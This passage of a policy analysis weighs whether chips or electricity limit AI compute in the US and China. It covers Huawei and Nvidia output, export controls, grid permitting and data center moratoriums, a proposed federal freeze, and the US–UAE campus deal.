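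By 2026 chips seemed at least as scarce as power. Stratechery quotes C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, telling investors that cloud companies had planned their power supply five or six years ahead and now saw TSMC's silicon as the bottleneck. Wei was repeating what a customer's customer had told him, and TSMC benefits when investors think its products are in short supply. But *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) also reports shortages of memory and of TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, the researcher Lennart Heim says factories, memory and gas turbines are all short at once.

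Demand for uninstalled AI chips is better evidence of whether a country is short of power or chips than rental prices are, because a rented chip comes with its electricity and would be expensive under either shortage. In a country short of power, buyers would stop ordering chips that they had to leave in a warehouse. Instead, suppliers struggled to fill orders in 2026, which suggests that many buyers expected to have power for more chips. Some sites can have idle chips while the country as a whole is still short of them, since chips can go to whoever has spare power.

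Growth in power capacity hasn't slowed as it would under a hard limit. Epoch AI found that the power capacity of the largest data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. It also cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each increase their power about 2.5- to 3-fold in 2026. This fits the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which power isn't expected to stop the growth of training runs before 2030.

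In 2026, American developers who depended on the grid faced a power shortage, especially in places like Northern Virginia. Power probably did not limit AI scaling in the country as a whole, but it could soon. Anthropic has estimated that the American AI sector will need at least 50 GW by 2028, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect utilities to add less than 10 GW of gas plants a year until then.

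### How short of chips is China?

The best estimates of China's own chip supply are for Huawei. Epoch AI modeled how many Ascend chips Huawei could make from the available parts and compared that with Nvidia's output.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| Chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100-equivalents, 2026 | 880,000 | 23 million |
| H100-equivalents, 2028 | About 1 million, using only Chinese-made memory | Nearly 100 million |

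Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and each has roughly seven times the computing power, so Nvidia produces about 25 times as much computing power in total. Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% at the extremes of Epoch's range. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the computing power of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

High-bandwidth memory is the scarcest part. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. About 750,000 use a slower kind of memory, which suits only some of the work of running a model. The remaining 510,000 depend on foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled. These companies bought about 13 million stacks before American controls took effect. The Decoder reports that Samsung shipped 7 million of them in the month between the announcement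 and the start of the controls. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

Huawei's logic dies are also a problem. SMIC, which makes them, fits about half as many transistors into each square millimeter as TSMC does on the process for Nvidia's newest chips. Larger dies would make up for this, but they are more likely to contain defects. In Epoch's illustration, a process that yields 70% good dies for a 137-square-millimeter phone chip would yield only 12% at 800 square millimeters. Huawei shrank its AI dies from about 665 to 400 square millimeters in 2026, probably so that fewer would be defective.

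Analysts disagree about whether memory or SMIC's chip production limits Huawei more. SemiAnalysis forecast in 2025 that SMIC would soon have more than enough capacity, since millions of Ascend dies would need at most 20,000 of the 45,000 advanced wafers it could process each month. Tom's Hardware said SMIC's low yields were a further limit. SMIC's factories were almost full by late 2026, so extra memory might not have raised Huawei's output by as much as SemiAnalysis expected.

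Estimates of Huawei's chip output vary widely, but even a high estimate leaves it far behind Nvidia. For 2025, Tom's Hardware estimated 200,000 to 300,000 chips and Epoch estimated 800,000. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, deliberately assumed high production of 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. On that assumption, Huawei would still produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, falling to 2% in 2027 because Nvidia's output grows faster.

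Electricity is much less of a problem for China. According to an analyst quoted in the Delaware Valley Journal, China connected 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024, about ten times as much as the United States. That comparison overstates China's lead, because 83% of the new capacity was wind and solar, which are less dependable. But if all of the wind and solar counted at the 13% of capacity that PJM credits to solar, and the 54 GW of new coal and gas at the 78% it credits to gas, China would still have added almost 90 GW of dependable capacity in a year. That is about six times what Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect America to add, although their figure subtracts plant closures and China's doesn't. Even if each Huawei chip needed 2 kW, including its share of cooling and networking, all of the company's 2026 output would need only 3 GW.

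### One more chip in each country

In a country that is short of chips but not of power, an extra chip adds all of its computing power. At a site that is short of power, the owner can switch on a new chip only by switching off older ones that draw as much electricity, so the site gains only the difference. If the new chip provides an amount of compute *c*, and *e* stands for compute per kilowatt, then:

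net gain = *c* × (1 − *e* of the old chips ÷ *e* of the new chip)

Epoch AI estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year. At that rate, a new chip that replaces chips one year older, drawing the same total power, adds 29% of its own compute, since 1 − 1/1.4 is 0.29. It adds 49% if the replaced chips are two years older and 64% if they are three years older. Replacing chips of the same generation adds nothing.

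The H200 is an extreme case because it has no more computing power than the H100. An American owner short of electricity would gain no computing power by replacing H100s with H200s, and would lose some by replacing newer chips with them. In China, each H200 would add one H100-equivalent, provided Beijing allows the import.

This matters for one of the main arguments for export controls, that selling chips to China leaves fewer for American buyers. The American rule of January 2026 partly reflects that concern, since it caps H200 shipments to China and protects supply for American customers. If American developers were short of power, these provisions would prevent little or no loss. If they are short of chips, they could lose more compute than the exported H200s provide, because newer chips get more compute out of each gigabyte of scarce memory. The evidence from 2026 favors a chip shortage,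 so the concern about supply was still reasonable.

The argument for denying China compute does not depend on America being short of power. By May 2026, the United States had approved the sale of about 879,000 chips to China. Counting each as one H100, they have about as much computing power as Huawei's entire output for 2026, but less than 4% as much as Nvidia's. Delivering all of them would have given China about twice as much new computing power that year as Huawei alone could supply. America would have lost only a few percent of its new supply, even if it were short of chips rather than power.

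However, an American power shortage would make it more important to deny China chips. Suppose the United States has ten units of compute and China has one. If the United States sells China chips worth another unit, its lead falls from ten times to five times. To restore the tenfold lead, American developers would have to add ten units of their own. They might manage that by buying more chips if they had plenty of power, but not during a shortage.

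Supporters of chip sales can argue the opposite from the same shortage. If American data centers can't power more chips, selling them to China takes nothing from American buyers, and blocking the sale costs Nvidia revenue with no benefit at home. This is a good reply to the argument that exports reduce American supply, but it doesn't address the argument for denying China computing power. People who believe America is short of power should therefore decide on chip sales mainly by how much harm they expect from more Chinese computing power. American companies can also install chips in other countries with spare electricity, where the chips keep their full value even if the American grid is full.

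### Trading electricity for chips

China can use its plentiful electricity to run less efficient chips in larger numbers. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 of its Ascend 910C chips in 16 racks with a fast network, while Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 joins 72 chips in one rack.

The compute figures in the table come from published specifications and from Epoch AI's production estimates, which imply that a 910C has about 0.8 times the computing power of an H100. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the Nvidia rack's speed as 720,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers. Multiplying that by 4 bits gives a total processing performance of 2.88 million, or about 180 H100s. The Nvidia power figure assumes about 2 kW per GB200, as in a 150 MW cluster of 74,000 GB200s. The Huawei power figure is the least certain number in the table. It assumes 1.5 kW per chip, slightly more than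 an H100 needs in a cluster of the same size.

| | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | Huawei ÷ Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Computing power, in H100-equivalents | About 300 | About 180 | 1.7 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 49 TB | 13 TB | 3.7 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,230 TB per second | 576 TB per second | 2.1 |
| Power | About 580 kW (assumed) | About 145 kW | 4 |
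| Power per H100-equivalent | 1.9 kW | 0.8 kW | 2.4 |

The Huawei system has a higher rated speed, but it needs more than twice as much electricity for the same computing power. A Chinese buyer can easily accept this. The extra 1.1 kW per H100-equivalent comes to about 9,600 kilowatt-hours a year. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost about $770, less than 1% of the price of an H200 on China's unofficial market in late 2026.

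China can use more electricity to make up for less efficient chips, but this also takes more high-bandwidth memory, which would run short long before electricity did. For each H100-equivalent, the Huawei system uses about 160 gigabytes of this memory and the Nvidia rack uses about 75, so China needs more than twice as much of the part that it finds hardest to get. Matching Nvidia's 2026 output with 910Cs would take about 29 million chips. At 1.5 kW each, they would need 43 GW, about half of the dependable capacity that China added in 2024. They would also need about 230 million stacks of memory, 18 times what Chinese companies had stockpiled before the controls.

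Larger systems are also harder to use well. In the CloudMatrix 384, all the chips can exchange data at full speed at once. Huawei cannot do this with the 8,192 chips of its next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, so distant chips must share slower connections. Epoch AI notes that Huawei doesn't publish the figures needed to judge how much this slows the system. The design suits some work. Large models are often divided into many "experts", and each piece of text is sent to a few of them. This involves many very small messages, and Huawei says that 96% of them are only two bytes long. Training is more demanding. DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model, R2, on Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia's, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help.

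Using more power to make up for a shortage of chips therefore helps China most when it runs finished models, where memory bandwidth often matters more than arithmetic. In 2028, the chips Huawei could make using only Chinese memory would have 3.2% of the total memory bandwidth of Nvidia's output, compared with about 1% of its arithmetic capacity.

### What would reverse the asymmetry

Chinese memory makers could expand faster than expected. CXMT, the largest, was starting about 5,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI cites a forecast of 100,000 by 2028. Under an optimistic assumption about all Chinese producers, Epoch calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be 14 to 20 times Huawei's 2026 output, but only 12 to 18% of Epoch's estimate for Nvidia in 2028. Each Nvidia chip the United States withheld would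 then matter less, because it would be a smaller part of China's supply. Smuggled memory would help Huawei less. Epoch estimates that even if China smuggled in ten times as much memory as it produced in 2028, worth over $40 billion, Huawei would reach only 11% of Nvidia's output.

More memory would also change which controls matter. Epoch estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has access to 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Chinese producers can supply to Huawei, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte grows from 2.7 times to 9 times. Controls on memory and the machines that make it therefore matter most in the next few years, while controls on lithography, which keep SMIC's transistors large, matter more after that.

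A Chinese breakthrough in lithography would remove this second limit, but Epoch doesn't expect China to produce its own advanced machines until after 2030. Huawei's alternative, LogicFolding, is to stack two or more logic dies. Huawei plans to use the method in its AI chips from 2030 and aims to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometer process in 2031. The stacked chips would use more electricity than real 1.4-nanometer chips, which matters less in a country with plenty of power. They are also harder to make, especially large ones. At the defect rate in Epoch's phone-chip illustration, about half of the stacks of two small phone dies would work, but only about 1% of the stacks of two 800-square-millimeter dies. Export controls don't cover many of the machines that bond the dies, so governments could still restrict them.

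A large expansion of electricity supply would end any American power shortage. RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* projects that faster grid connections and permits, better use of existing transmission lines and extra generation could add a lot of power for data centers by 2030. On-site power plants could have the same effect sooner. American developers would then be able to run every chip they could buy, so each chip sold to China would deprive an American buyer of that chip's full compute. The argument that export controls preserve chip supply for American buyers would be strongest in this case, but the argument that they deny China compute would still depend on how many chips China could make for itself.

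## When power is the limit: utilities, grid operators and permitting authorities

Electricity probably didn't limit American AI as a whole in 2026, but it could soon. If it does, the people who approve sites and power connections will have much more influence over the pace of AI. Most of them work for utilities, state agencies and counties, and overseeing AI isn't part of their job.

### From request to connection

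A 300 MW data center can power about 230,000 H100s. At least six bodies can delay a developer who wants to build one in Virginia, and the developer usually deals with several of them at once.

1. The county decides whether a data center can go on the land at all. Local governments can ban data centers by ordinance or restrict them through zoning, as AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* explains.
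2. The electric utility studies whether its lines and substations can carry the load, then signs a contract to supply it. Julie Bolthouse, a Virginia land-use campaigner, told Ruddock (2025), in *The Real Race for an AI Moratorium*, that Dominion Energy had contracted to serve 47 GW of new load in her area, on a grid with a peak of 23 GW.
3. The state utility commission sets the terms of the contract. For contracts signed from January 2027, Virginia will require a 14-year commitment and collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt, according to Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026). For 300 MW, that is up to $450 million.
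4. The regional grid operator studies whether the high-voltage network can deliver the power and what upgrades it needs. In Virginia this is PJM, which covers 13 states and takes about two years over the study.
5. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves the rules and charges that PJM applies. It rarely considers a single data center, but by rejecting a rule it can leave every developer in the region waiting.
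6. The state environmental agency issues air permits for generators and stormwater permits for the construction site.

FERC regulates transmission, while states and local governments control siting and sales to customers. A president who wants data centers built quickly therefore can't simply overrule a county that refuses one, though the county can stop projects only within its borders.

### FERC and PJM try to speed up connections

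On 18 June 2026 FERC issued "show cause" orders requiring each of six regional grid operators to justify its existing rules for large loads or propose new ones. The operators run the grids in the Mid-Atlantic, the Midwest, the central states, New York, New England and California. According to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026), FERC wanted clearer studies, protection for other customers from the cost of upgrades, and rules for data centers that have their own power plants or can cut their demand on request. It also wanted operators to study power plants together with the loads they would serve. Howland's *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* (2026) reports that David LaCerte of FERC warned that the agency would dictate solutions if the operators failed to find them.

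PJM had already asked FERC to approve a plan to cut power to large customers who had not brought matching new generation, and to offer some of them an interim service. FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October. It found that the curtailment rules intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory, according to Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*. The second objection matters for governing AI through the grid, because a rule that cut off AI developers but spared other customers of the same size would be open to the same objection.

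PJM tried again on 16 November, proposing to study new power plants and large loads of 50 MW or more together in a single 12-month cycle, which PJM (2026) said would halve the time. Developers would have to show earlier that they were ready to build, to discourage speculative requests. PJM would also let a data center connect before the upgrades are finished if it agreed to reduce its demand within five minutes when told to. A customer who ignored such an instruction would lose the service for 120 days, and a second failure would end it.

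PJM expects to accept the first applications for the faster process in late November 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026), so the first results would come around the end of 2028. Some of the intended beneficiaries also oppose the process. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told PJM's board that a combined study could lead to longer delays, The Business Times reported in *Biggest US power grid proposes plan to regulators to cut wait times*. Miller's *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* (2026) makes a similar objection on behalf of companies that buy large amounts of electricity.

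Even if the study takes half as long, PJM would still be short of power plants. It faces a shortfall of about 6.8 GW and forecast that peak demand would grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, of which data centers would account for 30 GW. PJM said it chose to shorten its studies because that is the part its planners can influence.

The other operators proposed different rules, so developers will have reasons to prefer some regions. In New England, developers that want guaranteed service for a data center would have to bring new power supply. In the central states, the Southwest Power Pool would have other customers pay at most $25 million of the upgrade costs for each large site, and the developer would pay the rest. It would also offer a cheaper connection on which data centers must stop drawing power whenever the local price exceeds $25 per megawatt-hour.

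### Texas pauses its approvals

FERC has little authority over the main Texas grid, which ERCOT, a separate operator, runs under state supervision. By August 2026 data centers and other large customers had asked ERCOT for 474 GW of connections, as Walton (2026) reported in *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*. That was more than five times the grid's record demand. Many of the requests were speculative, and some developers had probably filed the same project in several places. A 2025 state law, Senate Bill 6, requires developers to disclose duplicates, prove that they control the site, pay for most of the upgrades and accept being cut off in an emergency.

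That month Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, ordered an audit of every data center in the queue and paused new grid connections until it was done. On 21 September he told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) to stop issuing permits as well. TCEQ's automated system kept clearing some construction permits anyway, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. After two advocacy groups noticed, the agency suspended those permits and shut the system down.

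Abbott lost the election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised a moratorium on new data centers. Ten days later his staff told TCEQ to resume permitting, which it had done by 17 November. The first permit appears to have gone to SpaceX for a $24 billion project (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze*). ERCOT's pause on grid connections remained in place, pending an audit report due by 10 December and a meeting of the state utility commission a week later.

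Developers then hurried to get permits before Hinojosa takes office on 19 January 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn*. She has said she doesn't think she can stop projects that already have approval, according to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*.

Some construction continued during the permit pause. The Houston Chronicle reviewed 14 projects and found that work had progressed at at least six, according to Off the Kuff's *The data center pause is officially over*. Some developers used permits that TCEQ hadn't suspended, and others had no active permit. Several said the agency had allowed them to continue. The effect of a permit pause therefore depends on inspectors and on a regulator willing to enforce it.

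Rystad Energy expects a renewed Texas pause to have modest effects. If it lasts until September 2027, it would delay about 3 GW. If Texas extended it for another year, the United States would have about 170 GW of data center capacity at the end of 2029 instead of 177 GW. The 7 GW difference is about three and a half months of growth at the pace Rystad expects in 2029 and 2030. Only 16% of the planned capacity that Rystad expects developers to build still needs approval. Slow construction already delays far more projects than the pauses do.

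### Other states and local governments

New York became the first state to impose a moratorium. By late July 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul had ordered a pause of up to one year on state environmental permits for data centers that use at least 50 MW. The legislature had passed its own one-year pause in June, with a 20 MW threshold, according to CRE Daily's *Fourteen States Debate Data Center Bans Amid Local Pushback*. Maine's legislature voted earlier in the year to bar permits until November 2027, but the governor vetoed the bill because it did not exempt one project with strong local support, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026).

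There is no official count of local moratoriums, and published counts differ widely. In late July the Bipartisan Policy Center counted 54, according to S&P Global, while Brookings put the number of localities at 100 or more. In August the National League of Cities found at least 76 local governments that had tried to adopt a moratorium or ban, most of them successfully, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (Adhikari, 2026), published by a company that monitors local government meetings, gives the highest figure, 632 jurisdictions by 10 September.

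Differences in method explain some of the gap. A search of meeting records finds small towns that national organizations miss, but it may also count places that only discussed a pause. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) lists 222 measures, 148 of them in force in April, but that total includes pauses on solar farms, wind farms, batteries and cryptocurrency mining. A safe estimate is at least 100 local data center moratoriums by the autumn, and several hundred is possible.

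Most of these measures are temporary. Bommarito found that they typically last 6 to 12 months, and *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that officials mostly use the time to write development standards.

On 3 November, voters in 10 states chose new limits in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. The most common limit was a cap on electrical demand, typically 25 MW. State laws often protect projects that already have approval, so the measures mainly affect later ones. They also make existing data centers more valuable by limiting new competition.

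The elections for governor could matter more. In *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*, Thomas (2026) calculates that the newly elected governors who might impose pauses will lead states with 41% of the country's planned data center capacity. The new governors of Georgia and Ohio, like Hinojosa, have promised a pause. But Rystad Energy notes that most of the winning Democrats campaigned on making data centers pay their grid costs, and it expects requirements for long contracts and collateral to outlast the moratoriums. Such terms would deter speculative developers more than leading AI companies. Virginia's maximum collateral is $1.5 billion per gigawatt, less than 3% of the roughly $55 billion per gigawatt that OpenAI has committed to Oracle.

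### Why these officials cannot target frontier AI

Nobody designed these approvals to control AI. Utility commissions protect customers from high bills, grid operators prevent blackouts, environmental agencies limit pollution, and counties settle disputes over land, water and noise. The voters behind the new limits mostly share these concerns. In *Midterm rout for data centers* (Mother Jones, 2026), a Florida organizer says the people he canvassed almost always raised utility bills and data centers.

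Utilities, grid operators and permitting authorities measure a data center's power use, water use and noise, which don't show what its computers are doing. An operator can switch the same chips within a day from training a frontier model to answering customers' questions, with little change in power use. Most data centers do work other than AI, which made up only about a quarter of data center workloads in 2025, according to Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*.

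A utility or agency that wanted to single out frontier AI would also have trouble defending the decision in court. Utilities generally have to serve customers on equal terms, and regulators have to justify decisions by the purposes in their governing laws. A commission can refuse a connection that would raise household bills, but it would have much less ground for refusing one because it feared the model a company planned to train there.

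The new flexible connections could change this a little. Data centers that accept them will have to install equipment that can cut their demand within minutes, and the grid operator will know that it works. A government could in principle use the same equipment to enforce a halt to training. It would need a new law, because operators may cut demand only for reasons in their approved rules, such as a power shortage, and it would have to deal with backup generators, which can keep the chips running without grid power.

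### How developers respond

Developers can avoid part of the process by generating their own electricity. According to Rystad Energy, about half of the planned data center capacity in Texas will be at sites that generate some or all of their own electricity. A site with no grid connection needs nothing from the grid operator and little from the utility or FERC.

A data center that generates its own power still needs approval from the county and the environmental agency. Gas turbines require air permits, which is why Rystad calls on-site power "no escape" from a Texas pause. New York's moratorium also works through environmental permits. If more data centers leave the grid, utilities and grid operators will lose much of their influence, while state environmental agencies will keep theirs.

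Grid operators are also trying to limit the advantages of on-site power for data centers that stay connected to the grid. Suppose a site uses 300 MW and has a 300 MW gas plant. If it can subtract all of its generation from its demand, it appears to need nothing from the grid and pays for very little transmission, yet it will depend on the grid whenever the plant breaks down. PJM has proposed to let such a customer subtract only 50 MW, so the site would have to arrange and pay for 250 MW of grid service.

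A second response is to build elsewhere in the United States. Local limits encourage this, since a developer blocked in one county can look in the next, but they constrain developers more when neighboring counties and states adopt them too, as many did in 2026. Moving takes time, but a company that plans several sites at once can send its chips to whichever opens first.

The third response is to build abroad. When Singapore paused new data centers between 2019 and 2022, companies built in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia instead. But Singapore is a small country with large neighbors, and the United States would be much harder to replace. The same Asterisk essay cites a projection that data center capacity in the Middle East will grow from 1 GW to 3.3 GW in five years, while Rystad expects the United States to add 121 GW between 2027 and 2030. If the United States paused new data centers,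 investors would expand foreign sites, but for the first few years those sites could probably absorb only a small part of the lost growth.

### The Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill

Senator Bernie Sanders said in December 2025 that he would push for a national moratorium on new data centers. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez then introduced a bill to impose one. Unlike most state and local officials, Sanders gave the risks of AI itself as one of his reasons, alongside electricity bills, the environment and jobs.

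The bill covers data centers with a peak load above 20 MW that also use high-performance racks or liquid cooling. It also covers any facility for developing or operating AI models at scale. The table compares the bill's threshold with the other 2026 thresholds. The chip counts assume 1.3 kW per H100.

| Rule | Threshold | Equivalent in H100s | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill | 20 MW, with dense racks or liquid cooling | About 15,000 | No new data centers until Congress passes certain laws |
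| Typical local ballot measure | 25 MW | About 19,000 | No new data centers |
| New York's order | 50 MW | About 38,000 | No state environmental permits for up to a year |
| PJM's proposal | 50 MW | About 38,000 | Registration and a grid study |

Epoch AI estimates that Meta used 27 MW to train Llama 3.1 405B, which is above the first two thresholds but well below New York's. Developers could still train a model of that size at a new site in New York, but not one of the much larger models that followed.

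Nat Purser, a policy advocate who wrote the Asterisk essay, considers the bill's definition too broad because ordinary cloud and business data centers can also exceed 20 MW and 20 kW per rack. It would cover some of them, but rack density separates AI hardware from ordinary computing better than a limit on megawatts alone. Together, two Nvidia servers with eight H100s each draw about 20 kW, and one of the company's newer 72-chip racks draws several times as much. The test can't distinguish frontier training from other work on the same kind of chip, such as running a finished model or simulating a drug.

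The moratorium would end only when Congress had passed laws that, among other things, require government review of AI products before release, protect against job losses and higher electricity prices, let communities veto data centers, ban subsidies for data centers, and require union labor. The bill would also block exports of computing hardware to countries without comparable AI rules.

A federal moratorium on data centres has little chance of becoming law soon. *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues) counts at least 47 winning congressional candidates who campaigned for one, fewer than a tenth of Congress. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but analysts expect gridlock while President Trump can veto bills, according to The National's *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (2026).

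### Would a construction freeze make AI safer?

Critics point out that a freeze would leave existing data centers running, so developers could continue to train better models in them. Most of developers' compute goes to inference, and a company that uses 70% of its compute this way could double the remaining 30% by cutting inference to 40%. It would lose customers and revenue, which limits how long it could do this. A freeze that exempted projects already under way, as most local freezes do, would also let about half of the capacity planned for 2027 and 2028 open as scheduled.

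They also say the delay would be a matter of months, and some arithmetic supports this for a short freeze. If the largest site's power keeps doubling every ten months and hardware keeps getting 40% more efficient each year, the site's computing power will grow about 3.2-fold a year. Suppose Congress stopped all construction for a year, with no exemptions, and owners replaced every old chip with the newest ones. Computing power would still grow 1.4-fold, which normally takes about three and a half months, so the largest site would end the year about eight and a half months behind schedule. If owners replaced no chips, it would be 12 months behind.

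The effect on AI models would probably be smaller, because researchers would continue to improve algorithms during the freeze and developers could rush to build once it ended. But this argument applies only to a short freeze. The Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill has no end date, and a strict five-year freeze would slow the growth of computing power enormously. Supporters could fairly reply that the estimate of a small delay assumes that Congress would give up early. Critics have a better political argument, which is that a freeze on hundreds of billions of dollars of investment would face constant pressure for repeal, and opponents would describe each month of it as a gift to China.

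Purser's third objection is that a moratorium led by progressives could make AI safety a "left" issue when it needs support from both parties. Events since then have weakened part of this argument. Two Republicans have backed limits, with Governor Abbott pausing approvals and Representative Nancy Mace supporting a moratorium in South Carolina. Mother Jones also reported that most Republicans oppose new data centers in their communities.

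Opposition to data centers is therefore not purely left-wing. But it doesn't imply support for regulating frontier AI, since someone who objects to a noisy building next door may have no view on whether governments should test AI models. A reader who replied to Purser saw this as a reason to support the bill, arguing that people who worry about jobs or the environment will listen to warnings about AI from politicians who take those concerns seriously. This is plausible, but so far the evidence shows that voters dislike data centers, not that the campaign has persuaded them to care about AI safety.

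The strongest argument for a freeze is that it would give Congress something to bargain with. Companies that want to build would have a reason to accept safety laws to get permission, whereas now they can lobby against those laws and build anyway. Ruddock, who supports moratoriums, writes that even a brief one gives communities time to work out longer-term rules. One campaigner she interviewed called the refusal to host data centers "a bit of leverage". Purser asks what Congress would do with the time, and would prefer it to fund an institute that evaluates frontier models, tighten chip controls and protect whistleblowers directly. Those measures would address the risks more precisely, but Congress could have passed them without a freeze, and a supporter can reasonably ask why it would pass them now.

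Bargaining works better with fewer demands. A company might accept a safety review to end a freeze, but under this bill the freeze would continue until Congress also agreed on jobs, subsidies and union labor. If ending the freeze required only a law on testing frontier models, the industry would have a clearer reason to support that law.

If Texas is typical, such bargaining tends to produce rules on cooling, water-use reporting, the grid and tax breaks. Hinojosa has promised to keep her moratorium until the legislature passes new protections, and on 12 November a state senator filed a bill containing such rules, with enough joint authors to make up a majority of the Senate.

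## Chips in exchange for energy: bargains with host countries

A developer who can't get power quickly in the United States can build in a country that has it. The host country offers electricity, land and often money. Almost no host makes advanced AI chips, so hosts need the US government to allow exports of American ones. The US and host governments trade chips for energy, and each can withhold something the other wants.

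The host country mainly offers a faster start. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, modeled the finances of a 100 MW AI data center in ten countries. In their model, opening a year late costs an American site about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value, more than a doubling of electricity prices would. They estimate that a typical project takes 22 months from approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany, not counting delays from the 2026 war with Iran. They call the results tentative because companies keep much of the relevant data private.

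The UAE's two-month lead over the United States is worth only about 1% of a data center's value, so its bargaining position depends on how much worse American delays become. In the model, one more year of delay moves the United States from second place to fifth, and a host could then ask for a lot. If chips are scarcer than power, as they probably were in 2026, American sites could have run most of the chips that go to Abu Dhabi, and the US government has less reason to allow their export.

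### Before and after construction

Before construction begins, either side can withdraw with little loss. The US government can refuse the export licenses, the developer can choose another country, and the host can refuse land and power.

Once the campus is running, the chips are on the host's territory, and the host can cut the power, raise taxes or take over the site. In response, the United States can withhold only later chips, software and technical support. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new 100 MW site earns nearly $200 million a month, so a 1 GW campus would lose around $2 billion for each month offline. The host would share that loss if it owned part of the campus.

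Political economists use the term "obsolescing bargain" for a deal in which the host government has little bargaining power before a foreign investor builds and a lot afterwards. The term comes from Raymond Vernon's 1970s work on foreign investors in mines and oil fields. Data centers fit the pattern only partly, because a mine can produce for decades while chips fall behind within a few years.

### The US–UAE campus

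President Trump and the UAE's president unveiled the largest of these bargains in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 5 GW campus whose first gigawatt would be the largest such deployment outside the United States. G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the project. OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are also involved in the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE. The table draws on Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official* (2026), El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* and the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

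| | What the two sides agreed | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 5 GW, beginning with 1 GW | First 200 MW almost finished in October; everything after the first gigawatt still on paper |
| Chips | American approval for thousands of advanced chips, November 2025 | First delivery in May; G42 and eight US companies can import without a license since July |
| Security | UAE cuts AI ties with China and runs the chips in a "Regulated Technology Environment" under joint oversight | A US export control officer works in the country |
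| Ownership | G42 leads, with American partners | G42 must become a US company by 6 April 2027 or reapply for its approval |
| Investment | $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, including money for Stargate's American data centers | Due over the decade |

The November 2025 approval was small compared with the campus. ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026) reports that it covered the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. At 2 to 2.5 kW each, including cooling and networking, these would need 70 to 90 MW, less than half of the campus's first 200 MW. A 5 GW campus could run at least 2 million of them. By approving chips in small batches, the United States could check how the UAE handled each batch before sending the next.

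The July 2026 rule ended this approach for the main buyers. Emirati government agencies, G42, its cloud company Core42, and Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI can now receive advanced chips in the UAE without a license. Everyone else there still needs one. According to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), other companies can ask to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary decides within 30 days.

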